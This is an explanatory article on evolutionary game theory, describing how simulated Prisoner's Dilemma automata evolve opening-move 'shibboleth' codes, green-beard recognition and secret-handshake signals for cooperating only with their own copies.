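# How evolving agents come to recognise their own copies and exclude everyone else

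## Games, evolution and ways of recognising a copy

A shibboleth is a word or habit that separates the members of a group from outsiders. The term comes from Judges 12, in which the men of Gilead hold the fords of the Jordan and order fugitives from the tribe of Ephraim to say "shibboleth" before they cross. The Gileadites kill those who say "sibboleth" instead, and forty-two thousand Ephraimites die.

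Computer programs can evolve a similar test without anyone designing it. *Is Tribalism a Natural Malfunction?*, an essay for Nautilus by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University, describes programs that he and his colleague John Miller evolved. These programs cooperate only with partners that answer a fixed pattern of moves. Many agents of this kind are copies of one another, meaning that they run the same strategy, usually because they descend from a common ancestor. They have no names and no memory of past partners, so they have to tell copies from strangers by other means, such as this pattern of moves.

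### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most work on the question uses one game, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The table gives the points a player earns.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does: 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who each maximise their own score will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that any four payoffs in the same order produce the same dilemma. Many authors also require steady cooperation to score at least as well as taking turns to exploit each other. These payoffs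 meet that condition, since taking turns gives each player an average of only 2.5 points a round.

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. They wanted to see whether people would reach what is now called the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own move. The equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, and the colleagues did not stick to it. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, pointed out that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. He also distinguished games with a known last round from games without one.

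If both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Nothing done in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, avoid this by letting each round lead to another with a fixed probability δ, which makes the average game 1/(1 − δ) rounds long. Without a known last round, the players can't reason backwards from it, and defecting now can lower the defector's payoff in later rounds.

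Two common strategies for the repeated game are Always Defect and Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, two Tit-for-Tat players earn 30 points each and two Always Defect players earn 10 each. When the two strategies meet, Always Defect earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while Tit-for-Tat earns 9. Tit-for-Tat loses that match, but a player facing Tit-for-Tat scores much more by also playing it (30 points) than by always defecting (14). With these payoffs, Tit-for-Tat remains the better reply whenever the game lasts more than two rounds on average. Tit-for-Tat also won Robert Axelrod's tournament of programs submitted by game theorists, in which each game lasted 200 rounds.

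### Strategies as small machines

To let strategies evolve, a researcher must write them in a form that random mutation can alter piece by piece. A common choice is the finite automaton, a small program with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, cooperate or defect, and which state comes next, given the partner's last move. Miller (1989) evolved such automata in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma decades before his work with DeDeo.

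As an automaton, Tit-for-Tat needs two states. It starts in state A, where it cooperates, and stays there as long as its partner cooperates. If the partner defects, it moves to state B, where it defects until the partner cooperates again, and then it returns to A. Changing one rule, so that the automaton never leaves B, turns it into Grim, a strategy that cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects for the rest of the game. In the automaton models, "war" means permanent defection against a partner, so this one change is enough to produce it.

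An automaton's only information about its partner is the sequence of moves in the current game. It returns to its starting state when a new game begins, so it keeps no memory of earlier partners. It can therefore recognise a copy only from the moves played, unless the researcher adds another source of information.

Different automata can also behave identically. Always Defect needs only one state, but an automaton with twenty states plays the same strategy if it defects in all of them. Other automata contain states that they never enter against their usual partners. Changes to those states don't affect the score until the automaton meets an unfamiliar partner.

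### One generation of simulated evolution

The procedure of García and van Veelen is typical. It starts with a population of automata, usually all playing Always Defect. The computer pairs them at random, lets each pair play a repeated game and adds up the points. It then picks a parent for each place in the next generation. An agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its score, so an agent with 30 points is three times as likely to be picked as one with 10. Each new agent has a small probability of mutating. A mutation adds a state, deletes one, changes the move attached to a state or changes which state a rule leads to. The cycle repeats many times.

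This procedure does not reward cooperation in itself. Suppose every game lasts one round and a share *p* of a large population cooperates. Cooperators then earn 3*p* points on average, and defectors earn 1 + 4*p*. Defectors are ahead by 1 + *p* for any value of *p*, so the cooperators die out.

In longer games, how well a strategy does depends on which strategies are already common. A strategy invades a population when it starts out rare and spreads. A lone Tit-for-Tat player among Always Defect players earns 9 points in ten rounds, while the defectors earn 10 from one another, so selection works against it. If Tit-for-Tat makes up more than one seventeenth of a large population, about 6 percent, its players meet each other often enough to come out ahead. Growing from one agent to 6 percent is the hard part, and any strategy that cooperates only with its own copies faces the same problem.

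A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, in the plain version given by Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a rare mutant cannot successfully invade it. The exact definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) takes from the biologist John Maynard Smith, compares payoffs. Write π(X | Y) for what strategy X earns against strategy Y. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy B, one of two conditions holds:

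- π(A | A) > π(B | A), so that the mutant does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
- π(A | A) = π(B | A) and π(A | B) > π(B | B), so that the mutant does equally well against the residents, but worse than they do once it starts to meet its own kind.

Tit-for-Tat passes the test against Always Defect because it earns 30 points against its own copy, while Always Defect earns 14 against Tit-for-Tat. It fails against Always Cooperate because both strategies cooperate in every round of every pairing, so all pairings yield 30 points and neither condition holds. The share of Always Cooperate then rises and falls by luck alone. This is neutral drift, the build-up of inherited changes that do not affect payoffs when they arise.

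Always Defect can't invade a population of pure Tit-for-Tat, but it can invade after drift has made Always Cooperate common, which behaves just like Tit-for-Tat when there are no defectors. Always Defect scores 50 points against Always Cooperate in ten rounds, so once Always Cooperate has drifted above four ninths of the population, a single Always Defect mutant averages more than 30 points and spreads. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion.

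Populations of defectors can also be invaded indirectly. Among defectors, a strategy that defects first and then copies its partner earns the same 10 points as everyone else, so it can become common by drift. A mutant that cooperates for two moves and then copies its partner will draw the first strategy into cooperation and earn 27 points. According to García and van Veelen, no strategy in the repeated game is evolutionarily stable once the set of possible strategies is rich enough, and there is some indirect route out of every equilibrium. They therefore expect populations to move back and forth between cooperation and defection, however sophisticated the agents are. Claims that a particular strategy is the stable way to play usually depend on leaving out the mutants that would displace it.

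Simulations have finite populations, in which even a disadvantageous mutant sometimes takes over by chance. The useful measure is therefore the fixation probability, the chance that a strategy ends up as the only one left. For a neutral mutant, which has neither an advantage nor a disadvantage, this probability is 1/*N* in a population of *N* agents, because everyone eventually descends from one of the present agents and each is equally likely to be that ancestor. Selection favours a mutant if its fixation probability is above 1/*N*.

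### Why copies are worth helping

Biologists met the problem of cooperation in another form. A worker bee that leaves no offspring of its own ought to be a dead end for its genes, and yet such workers exist. W. D. Hamilton's answer in 1964 was that a gene can also spread through the offspring of other individuals who carry it. Under Hamilton's rule, in the statement of Birch and Okasha (2015), natural selection favours a gene for a social behaviour if and only if

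*rb* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* the cost to the actor and *r* the relatedness between them. Costs and benefits are in units of reproductive success, or expected number of offspring, as LSE's *The philosophy of social evolution part 2* (2017) puts it. Between full siblings *r* is typically one half, so helping a sibling pays, in this sense, if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

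Whether selection favours helping depends on relatedness, *r*, at the gene that causes the behaviour, even if two individuals differ everywhere else in the genome. *Greenbeards* (Gardner and West, 2010) analyses the green beard, a gene or set of linked genes that makes its carriers display a marker, recognise it in others and help those who have it. Let *p* be the share of carriers in a large, well-mixed population. A carrier meets another carrier with probability *p* and helps only then, at a cost *c* to itself and a benefit *b* to the other. Its average cost is therefore *pc*, and the average benefit it gives is *pb*. Since every recipient carries the gene, *r* is 1 and the net effect is *pb* − *pc*, or *p*(*b* − *c*). This is positive whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, however rare carriers are, and the advantage grows in proportion to their share of the population.

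The biologist David Queller had argued that Hamilton's rule does not cover such cases. The average relatedness between partners in a well-mixed population is zero, so he concluded that some other kind of advantage must explain them. Gardner and West reply that the average should include only the partners who actually receive help, and relatedness among those is complete. On their account, recognition is so valuable because an agent that helps only exact copies of itself can act as if its relatedness to its partner were one, even when surrounded by strangers.

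The Prisoner's Dilemma roughly fits this reasoning. With the payoffs above, cooperating costs the player 1 or 2 points and gives the partner 3 or 4, depending on what the partner does, so neither *b* nor *c* has a single value. But the benefit is larger than the cost either way, and two copies that switch from mutual defection to mutual cooperation each gain 2 points per round.

Philosophers have argued over a related case, in which a player faces an exact replica of themselves. One view is that both players must make the same move, so the player should cooperate and get 3 points instead of 1. The argument can also apply to an imperfect replica. If the partner makes the same move with probability *q*, cooperating yields 3*q* points on average and defecting yields 5 − 4*q*, so cooperating yields more when *q* is above five sevenths. The opposing view is that the player should defect, because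 their choice does not cause the replica's choice and defecting earns more points whatever the replica does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both positions still have committed defenders.

A simulation can run without settling that dispute, because selection acts on scores and the agents need not reason about each other. The harder problem is that both sides of the philosophical argument assume the player already knows its partner is a replica, whereas an automaton in a mixed population has to detect whether its partner is one.

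### Four ways to recognise a copy

An agent may recognise its copies by an inherited marker, or tag, which others can see and react to but which has no direct effect on payoffs. It may instead open each game with a fixed sequence of moves and cooperate afterwards only if its partner's moves match. If agents can communicate before they play, they can use a message to identify their copies. If they can read each other's programs, they can compare the code directly. CliqueBot, for example, cooperates only with partners whose source code is identical to its own.

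A shibboleth, or recognition code, is a signal that an agent requires before it cooperates and that in practice only its copies give correctly. It is also called a handshake if it consists of opening moves or messages. Mimics, which give the right signal and then defect, can exploit markers, moves and messages, but they would fail a letter-for-letter comparison of programs because their code differs from the original. Moves also count towards the score, so whenever two copies both defect to signal to each other, each gets 2 points fewer for that round than if both had cooperated.

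## A recognition code made of moves

DeDeo and Miller wanted to study how cooperation first appears and, as DeDeo wrote in 2017, expected Tit-for-Tat to take over. They had not planned to evolve programs that test each other with their opening moves.

### From disorder to a single machine

DeDeo writes in Nautilus that the programs had a simple language to compute with and enough memory to react to earlier moves. They ran on a supercomputer in Texas. In each generation, the programs played the repeated game, and the more successful ones passed on their strategies with occasional random changes. DeDeo and Miller meant these changes to imitate the errors people make when they hand down a culture.

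Nobody sorted the programs into groups beforehand. Some readers objected that the groups could not be real unless someone had programmed them in. DeDeo replied the next month in a follow-up, *When Did Tribalism Get To Be So Fashionable?* (Nautilus, 2017), that human groups don't begin with a signed contract either.

A plot in DeDeo's essay shows how the population developed from moves that at first looked random. Around generation 300 the rate of cooperation rose steeply, while one machine took over almost the whole population and drove the others to extinction. Cooperation collapsed around generation 450, and the population then alternated between eras of high and low cooperation. The first era of cooperation therefore lasted about 150 generations, but later ones may have been longer, since DeDeo writes elsewhere in the essay that a machine typically dominated for "hundreds of generations".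 He attributes the collapses to inherited errors in the code, which eventually stopped a dominant machine's descendants from recognising one another.

A code shows up only in the first few moves of each game and in what happens when the dominant machine meets a stranger. The alternation between cooperation and defection would not have revealed it because, as García and van Veelen argue, populations in the repeated game move between the two anyway. The high rate of cooperation would not have revealed it either, because a population of Tit-for-Tat players also cooperates nearly all the time.

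DeDeo and Miller found the code by studying the machines' structure, which at first made no sense to them. After filling pads of graph paper, they realised that the dominant machines were using moves to identify their own copies. DeDeo does not describe the steps, but anyone who has the program can test for a code by first letting a machine play its own copy and recording the moves until both settle into constant cooperation. The next step is to replay the game several times, changing one of the partner's opening moves each time. If every change leads to permanent defection, the opening is a code.

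### How the machine works

DeDeo gives the example C D D C D C, where C means cooperate and D means defect. A machine with this code plays the six moves in order as long as its partner plays the same move in each round. If all six moves match, it cooperates for the rest of the game. After any mismatch, it defects in every remaining round.

The table shows this as a finite automaton. It is reconstructed from DeDeo's description, since he did not publish the rules of any of the evolved machines.

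| State | Move | Next state if partner cooperates | Next state if partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 2 | War |
| 2 | D | War | 3 |
| 3 | D | War | 4 |
| 4 | C | 5 | War |
| 5 | D | War | 6 |
| 6 | C | Peace | War |
| Peace | C | Peace | Peace |
| War | D | War | War |

Each of the machine's first six states uses its move to send one element of the code to the partner, and its two exits to check the partner's move in the same round. The machine has no stored list of moves and no separate part that compares them. An unmutated copy inherits together the signal, the check and the reward for passing the check, as a green beard's carrier does.

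A partner can't learn the code by watching, because both players move at the same time. By the time it sees the machine defect in round 2, it has already made its own second move. To imitate the code, it would need to remember the sequence from an earlier game, which these automata can't do. In practice, a program either inherits the code or acquires it through a chance mutation.

DeDeo writes of "permanent cooperation" after the code. Read literally, as in the table, this means the machine stays in Peace whatever its partner does. A mimic could therefore exploit it by playing the six moves correctly and then always defecting. In a 100-round game with the payoffs used so far, both players would earn 12 points during the code. The mimic would then earn 5 points in each of the other 94 rounds and finish with 482, while the machine would stay at 12.

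This would not happen if a defection in Peace led to War. The mimic would then gain 5 points in round 7 and 1 point in each of the last 93 rounds, bringing its total to 110, far below what a loyal copy earns. The machine would get 105. The change would not affect play between two copies, because neither ever defects in Peace. State 6 and Peace would become identical, each cooperating as long as the partner does, so seven states would be enough. DeDeo's description of how the machines treat strangers fits both versions, and the evolved machines may have differed in how they responded to a defection in Peace.

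### A game of 100 rounds

The payoffs show how such a machine could come to dominate. Suppose again that every game lasts 100 rounds, with the usual payoffs. When two copies meet, they make the same move in every round:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play | C | D | D | C | D | C | C | |
| Each earns | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 94 × 3 = 282 | 294 |

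Two players who cooperated from start to finish would earn 300 points each. The code contains three defections, and each one lowers both copies' scores by 2 points, so each copy earns 294, a loss of 2 percent. In a game of only ten rounds, the same code would leave each copy with 24 points out of a possible 30, a loss of one fifth, so a code of this length takes a small share of the score only when games are long.

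Always Defect fails the test in round 1, when the machine cooperates and gets 0 while Always Defect gets 5. The machine defects from then on, and both players earn 1 point in each of the remaining 99 rounds, so the machine finishes with 99 points and Always Defect with 104. The position of the first C in the code doesn't change these totals, because both players defect and earn 1 point in every round before it, and Always Defect then fails the test on the first C. Against this partner, any code with a C in it scores exactly one point less than defecting throughout.

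Tit-for-Tat gets one round further:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine plays | C | D | D | |
| Tit-for-Tat plays | C | C | D | |
| Machine earns | 3 | 5 | 98 × 1 = 98 | 106 |
| Tit-for-Tat earns | 3 | 0 | 98 × 1 = 98 | 101 |

Tit-for-Tat cooperates in round 1, as the code requires. In round 2 it copies the machine's first move and cooperates again, but the code requires a defection, so the machine is in War from round 3 on. In round 3 Tit-for-Tat copies the machine's round 2 defection, and it keeps defecting after that because the machine does. Grim fares the same, since the machine's defection in round 2 makes Grim defect permanently.

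Always Cooperate makes the same mistake in round 2 and never retaliates. The machine gets 3 points in the first round and 5 in each of the other 99, for a total of 498. Always Cooperate ends with 3.

Once the machine has taken over, nearly every game is against one of its copies. The residents then average close to 294 points, while a lone Tit-for-Tat player averages 101, a lone Always Defect player 104 and a lone Always Cooperate player 3. If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the score, Tit-for-Tat is about a third as likely as a resident to be picked for each place in the next generation. If it holds 1 percent of the places, it can expect about a third of 1 percent in the next generation and about a ninth of 1 percent in the one after. Outsiders die out because they score too little to leave descendants, which DeDeo describes as being killed off, although no program in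 the model attacks another.

A stranger can't do much better by playing differently, either. A partner that misses a move of the code can earn at most 108 points, little more than a third of what a copy earns. To earn that much, it has to match the first five moves, defect against the machine's C in round 6 and then keep defecting. When the machine is rare, however, it does worse than Tit-for-Tat players, because they earn 300 points from one another and it earns only 106 from them.

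War hurts the machine almost as much as its partner. If the machine met Tit-for-Tat, detected the mismatch in round 2 and cooperated from round 3 on, Tit-for-Tat would defect once, in round 3, in response to the earlier defection. The two would then cooperate for 97 rounds, and each would finish with 299 points. War lowers the machine's score by 193 points and its partner's by 198. DeDeo compares this response to a suicide attack, and the figures support the comparison.

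The loss matters little once strangers are rare. If one partner in a hundred plays Tit-for-Tat, fighting it lowers a machine's average score by about 2 points per game. War also protects the machine against worse partners. A machine that cooperated after every mismatch would get nothing from Always Defect, whereas a machine in War gets at least 1 point per round and holds its partner to at most 1. War requires only one state and no information about what sort of stranger the machine has met.

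A game with a fixed last round raises another difficulty, since a copy that defected only in round 100 would get 296 points instead of 294. A small automaton cannot do this. After the code, its partner cooperates in every round, so the automaton receives the same input each time and can count rounds only by moving to a new state. If it returned to an earlier state, it would loop and never reach a defection that it had not already played. To defect in round 100 and in no earlier round of the cooperative phase, it needs at least 94 states for that phase alone.

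### Why the code contains defections

Each defection in the code lowers both copies' scores by 2 points, so a code of six cooperative moves would let them earn the full 300. But Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Always Cooperate would also pass, because none of them ever defects first. If the machine also responded to a later defection by defecting for the rest of the game, it would be Grim.

Cooperating with such partners would not lower the machine's score, since it would earn 300 points from each of them, but it would give the machine no advantage over them. A Tit-for-Tat player in the same population would also earn 300 points from every partner, so the shares of the two strategies would change only by chance. The code with defections gives its carriers an advantage once they are common, because they share the gains from cooperation only with each other.

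A single defection anywhere in the code is enough to keep out every strategy that never defects first, including Tit-for-Tat. If the code is *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₖ, Tit-for-Tat plays C, *m*₁, …, *m*ₖ₋₁, always one move behind. It passes only if *m*₁ is C and each later move equals the one before it, which means that every move in the code is C.

A code of six defections has the opposite fault, because Always Defect would pass it. The machine would then start cooperating in round 7 with a partner that always defects. To exclude both unconditional defectors and strategies that never defect first, a code therefore needs at least one C and one D.

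The two moves C D would already exclude all the well-known strategies mentioned so far in this section. A longer code mainly guards against accidental matches. An opponent that chooses each move by tossing a coin has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of passing a code of *k* moves. That is 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent, for C D D C D C, and 1 in 1,024 for a ten-move code. The mix of C and D does not affect these odds, so a long code can lose fairly few points if most of its moves are cooperative.

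The formula is only a rough guide to how often a stranger passes, though, because the programs in an evolving population don't choose their moves by tossing coins. An automaton with randomly assigned moves behaves like a coin-tosser for as long as it keeps entering new states. If it gets stuck in its first state, it repeats one move forever and can't produce a code that contains both moves. A mutated descendant of the dominant machine may still have the whole code. DeDeo argues that because the sequence was so hard to hit on by accident, only the dominant machine's descendants could benefit from the cooperation that followed it. The formula supports this argument as far as unrelated programs are concerned.

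### How well documented the runs are

DeDeo's essay in the magazine Nautilus leaves out most of the details needed to repeat the simulation, including the payoffs, number of rounds, population size and mutation rate. He does not call the machines finite automata, although his description fits them. He presents the six-move sequence as an example, so the machines that evolved may have used longer or shorter codes. The scores above therefore show how a code of this kind works and why it could win, but they are not measurements from his runs.

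Some of the missing details affect how much the result means. How much agents lose by using a code depends on the length of the game, as the ten-round example shows. An era of 150 generations would be much more remarkable if mutations were frequent than if they were rare. DeDeo also doesn't say how many populations he and Miller evolved, so it is hard to judge how regularly codes appeared, though he writes about the pattern as if it were typical.

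Neither man's list of publications up to 2022 includes a paper on these runs. DeDeo's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the Nautilus essay under press but no paper with Miller. Miller's *Vitae* (2022) lists no paper with DeDeo, even among the unpublished drafts. Miller's book *Ex Machina*, published later in 2022, evolves populations of interacting automata and has chapters on conflict, cooperation and communication. Neither the chapter titles nor the publisher's description mentions shibboleths or the work with DeDeo, so it is unclear whether the book reports the same runs.

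In *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Miller had already evolved automata with and without errors in the reports of a partner's moves, and found that the resulting strategies differed significantly. Such errors would matter greatly to a shibboleth machine, which will not cooperate with a partner after one wrong move, but DeDeo does not mention whether his and Miller's programs ever misread a partner's move.

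*Communication and cooperation* (Miller, Butts and Rode, 2002) describes a more closely related model, whose parameters are all on record. Its automata exchange messages and then play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs. Each state of an automaton either sends one of two messages or settles on a final move. Once an automaton has settled, it sends a third signal, which shows its partner that it has chosen a move but not which one. The messages have no built-in meaning, and an agent has no information about its partner except the messages it receives.

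In the simplest example, one automaton opens with message 1 and the other with message 2. The first has a rule that takes it from message 2 to cooperation, so it settles on cooperating. The second has a rule that takes it from the "I have chosen" signal to defection, so it defects and collects 5 points. To discourage endless talk, the model gives −5 points to an agent that never settles on a move and 2 points to a partner left waiting.

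The main experiment used 50 agents with four states each, all random at the start. In every generation, each agent played all the others. To fill each place in the next generation, the computer drew two agents at random and kept the one with the better average score. It then mutated half of the agents it had kept by picking one state in each and changing either that state's action or one of its exits.

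Miller and his co-authors had thought it reasonable to expect no cooperation, since messages cost nothing and nobody can retaliate after a single round. Mutual defection did prevail most of the time, but cooperation occasionally broke out. In about 1.6 percent of 5,000 generations, at least a tenth of the games ended in mutual cooperation. These outbreaks occurred an average of 3.5 times per thousand generations and lasted 4.5 generations on average. In a run of 50,000 generations, the gaps between them were irregular, ranging from 2 to 1,537 generations with a median of around 155. Two developers wrote the program separately in different languages, and the main findings held in both versions and under several other rules for selection, mutation and matching.

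Miller and colleagues trace the outbreaks to a succession of strategies, some that use communication and others that exploit it. The cooperative periods in their model were far shorter than the 150 generations in DeDeo's plot. The single round may be part of the reason, since an agent that has sent the right messages can defect without retaliation, whereas in a repeated game its partner still has many rounds in which to respond. The very high mutation rate and the small size of the automata may also have shortened the outbreaks, but nobody can separate these causes without DeDeo's parameters. The 2002 model, whose method is fully described, shows that automata can evolve signals with no preassigned meaning that support cooperation for a time.

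## How a code spreads among defectors

A shibboleth machine scores well when most of its partners are copies, but the first one to appear has no copies to meet. The economist Arthur Robson showed in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) that such a mutant can still spread if giving its signal doesn't lower its score. In this scheme, which Robson called a secret handshake, the mutant gives a signal that nobody else gives and checks each partner for it. It plays as the rest of the population does unless its partner gives the signal too, in which case it switches to a better way of playing.

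### When the gain lasts

Robson's simplest example is a coordination game. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both choose A, 1 point each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. A population in which everyone chooses B is evolutionarily stable, because a lone mutant that always chooses A gets 0 from every partner. A lone handshake mutant chooses B with the residents and gets 1 point, as they do, but two such mutants choose A with each other and get 2 points each. If a share *x* of a large population uses the handshake, its users average 1 + *x* points and everyone else gets 1, so the handshake has an advantage however rare it is.

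Once the handshake has spread through the whole population, everyone chooses A. A mimic that gave the signal and then chose B would get 0 instead of 2, so selection removes mimics and the improvement lasts.

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the handshake spreads among defectors in the same way. Its users get 1 point from each defector and 3 from each other, so if they make up a share *x* of the population, they average 1 + 2*x* points. But a mimic that gives the signal and then defects gets 5 points from every loyal user. If mimics make up a share *y*, they average 2*x* + *y* more points than loyal users. Robson therefore concluded that a population can cooperate in this game only for a while.

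He was more optimistic about the repeated game, where his argument seemed to make the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable". Handshake users can punish a mimic in later rounds, so mimicry need not benefit the mimic. García and van Veelen's result limits this conclusion. If every equilibrium of the repeated game can be left by some indirect route, a handshake can make cooperation inevitable at some point but cannot make it permanent.

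### Signals that nobody uses yet

Robson's mutants need a signal that no one else uses. Schlag (1993), in *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics*, notes that they can recognise other mutants that entered at the same time, while the residents cannot tell them apart. He objects that nothing in this model stops new kinds of mutant from entering endlessly, each with a new signal. He instead studies populations with a fixed set of free messages, where the handshake can fail.

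Schlag (1994), in *When Does Evolution Lead to Efficiency in Communication Games?*, gives an example with two messages and the A–B game above. Half the population sends each message. Everyone chooses B with partners who sent the same message and A with the rest. Each agent averages 1.5 points, although everyone could earn 2. The population stays there because a mutant cannot identify itself when both messages are already in use, and any other response to them lowers its score. Agents earn more from partners who sent the other message than from their own copies, which is the reverse of a shibboleth machine.

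With *n* messages the same arrangement yields 2 − 1/*n* points, so the payoff approaches 2 as the number of messages grows. But in a game with a third choice, Schlag constructs a stable population that earns less than the second-best outcome, no matter how many messages there are.

Defection is a dominant strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma: it is the better move whatever the partner does. This rules out the deadlock, but a population of defectors can still be invaded. If nobody sends message 2, residents can drift into cooperating with anyone who does, since a response that is never used doesn't affect their payoffs. A mutant that sends message 2 and defects then gets 5 points from each of these residents. Schlag's result for games with a dominant strategy implies that the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with free messages has no set of population states that is stable in his sense.

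This conclusion holds when mutants arise at random, without foresight. Schlag points out that mutual defection counts as stable under a definition that admits only mutants who foresee that their strategy will still be a best reply after they enter.

Machines that use their opening moves as a recognition code are unlikely to run out of codes. Six moves allow 62 codes that contain both cooperation and defection, and each extra move roughly doubles the number.

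### How many copies a code needs

In a 100-round game against Always Defect, a lone machine that uses the moves C D D C D C as its code scores one point less than the defectors score against one another. It therefore has to meet enough copies of itself to make up for that point.

Let *p* be the share of code machines in a large population in which everyone else always defects. The average scores are:

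- code machine: 294*p* + 99(1 − *p*) = 99 + 195*p*
- Always Defect: 104*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 + 4*p*

The machines are ahead when 191*p* is greater than 1, so their share must be above 1/191, or about 0.5 percent. The threshold for Tit-for-Tat is almost the same, at 1/197. In general, if the game lasts *n* rounds and the code contains *d* defections and at least one cooperative move, the threshold is 1/(2*n* − 2*d* − 3). Setting *d* to zero gives the threshold for Tit-for-Tat.

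The code machine does far worse against Tit-for-Tat. If *p* is the code machine's share of the population, the machine averages 106 + 188*p* points and Tit-for-Tat averages 300 − 199*p*, so the machine is ahead only when *p* is more than 194/387, slightly over half.

| Newcomer | Residents | Share needed, 100 rounds | Share needed, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code machine | Always Defect | 1/191 (0.5%) | 1/11 (9.1%) |
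| Tit-for-Tat | Always Defect | 1/197 (0.5%) | 1/17 (5.9%) |
| Code machine | Tit-for-Tat | 194/387 (50.1%) | 14/27 (51.9%) |

In small populations, a few copies are enough to pass the lower thresholds. Among 98 defectors, two code machines average about 101.0 points in 100-round games, and the defectors about 100.1. A lone machine scores about 1 percent less than its neighbours, so it needs luck to produce the second. If the computer picks parents in proportion to score, the machine has roughly a 26 percent chance of leaving at least two offspring in the next generation, ignoring mutation. A code cannot spread this way among Tit-for-Tat players, because a lone machine scores about a third as much as they do and would need fifty copies to match them.

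A new code also spreads poorly where another is already established. Machines with different codes defect permanently against each other, so the newcomers again need to make up about half the population. A new code can therefore spread only after the old one has lost its dominance.

When code machines and Tit-for-Tat are both rare among defectors, at shares *m* and *t*, the machines score 193*m* − 194*t* points more than Tit-for-Tat. Whichever strategy is more numerous therefore grows faster, and once established it can keep the other from spreading. DeDeo's expectation that Tit-for-Tat would take over was reasonable, since it needs only two states and has the slightly lower threshold, but many codes are possible and any of them might become established first. How often that happens depends on how easily mutation builds a code, which is unclear from DeDeo's account.

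Drift can also allow a code machine to invade a population of cooperators. If Always Cooperate has drifted above about 49.5 percent of a Tit-for-Tat population, even a single code machine averages more than the residents' 300 points. But it spreads by exploiting cooperators, and the code gives it no special advantage, because Always Defect can invade at practically the same threshold.

### Imitators and new handshakes

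Mimics end cooperation in the one-shot game, but not necessarily for good, because they leave behind a population of defectors. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) extended Robson's argument in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*. Their handshake users send a signal before each round, cooperate if their partner sends the same one, and defect otherwise. They invade a population of defectors, but mutants that imitate the handshake and always defect then invade them. A group with a different handshake can invade the imitators in turn, so play can cycle between cooperation and defection.

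The signal in this model can reduce its sender's payoff. In a single round with the usual payoffs, a signal that takes away *k* points would lower its users' average to 1 + 2*x* − *k*, where *x* is their share of the population, so they would need a share above *k*/2 to score more than silent defectors. Such a signal therefore creates the same kind of threshold as a code made of moves. It also puts mimics at a disadvantage after they have won, because they keep losing points by sending a signal that no longer benefits them.

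When mutations are very rare, a population spends nearly all its time between successful mutants. The amount of cooperation then depends on how long imitators take to appear compared with new handshakes. In the 1999 working paper, Wiseman and Yilankaya say that cooperation occurs half the time on average as the mutation rate approaches zero. In the version published in 2001, they claim only that it occurs "a positive fraction of the time", which is the safer claim to rely on.

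The two economists also simulated the model with mutation rates above zero. According to the working paper, cooperation could last for long periods, and it did better when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and when exploiting a cooperator added little to the payoff. In some cases, however, raising the payoff for exploitation increased cooperation, which surprised them.

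### From silence to signals and back

Robson, Wiseman and Yilankaya put their handshake mutants into the population themselves. In Miller and colleagues' main experiment, handshakes had to evolve among 50 random four-state automata, and cooperation appeared only in brief outbreaks. Miller and colleagues examined the strategies before, during and after many of these outbreaks and concluded that each outbreak goes through a cycle of five stages.

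Most of the time, silent defectors dominate. These automata defect in their first state, so they never send a message. An automaton that exchanged messages and then defected would score the same against silent defectors, but such strategies don't persist. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because these strategies risk the penalty for endless talk and use more of their states, so more mutations can harm them.

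A silent defector never enters its other three states, so mutations build up there by neutral drift. A single mutation that changes the first state from "defect" to "send a message" brings these states into use. Most of the resulting automata do badly. Occasionally, though, the previously unused states happen to produce cooperation if the partner also sent a message and defection if the partner stayed silent, so a single mutation has created a working handshake.

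The published mutation rules allow a rough estimate of how often a simple signaller appears among silent defectors. Half of all offspring mutate, and the mutation has to hit the first state, change its action and pick a message. About two in every fifty offspring of silent defectors should therefore start sending messages each generation. If their idle states are random, roughly one in forty will respond correctly to both a message and silence. A simple signaller should then appear about once every 25 generations. This is far more often than the outbreaks occur, so most signallers presumably vanish before they meet another.

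A lone signaller ends up in mutual defection with everyone and gets 1 point per game, like the silent defectors. If two of the fifty agents are signallers, each gets 3 points from the other, which raises its average to 1.04. That small lead is enough for them to spread, because selection in this model depends only on which of two randomly drawn agents scores higher. The two signallers can therefore expect to fill almost four places in the next generation, and their numbers can nearly double again in the generation after that.

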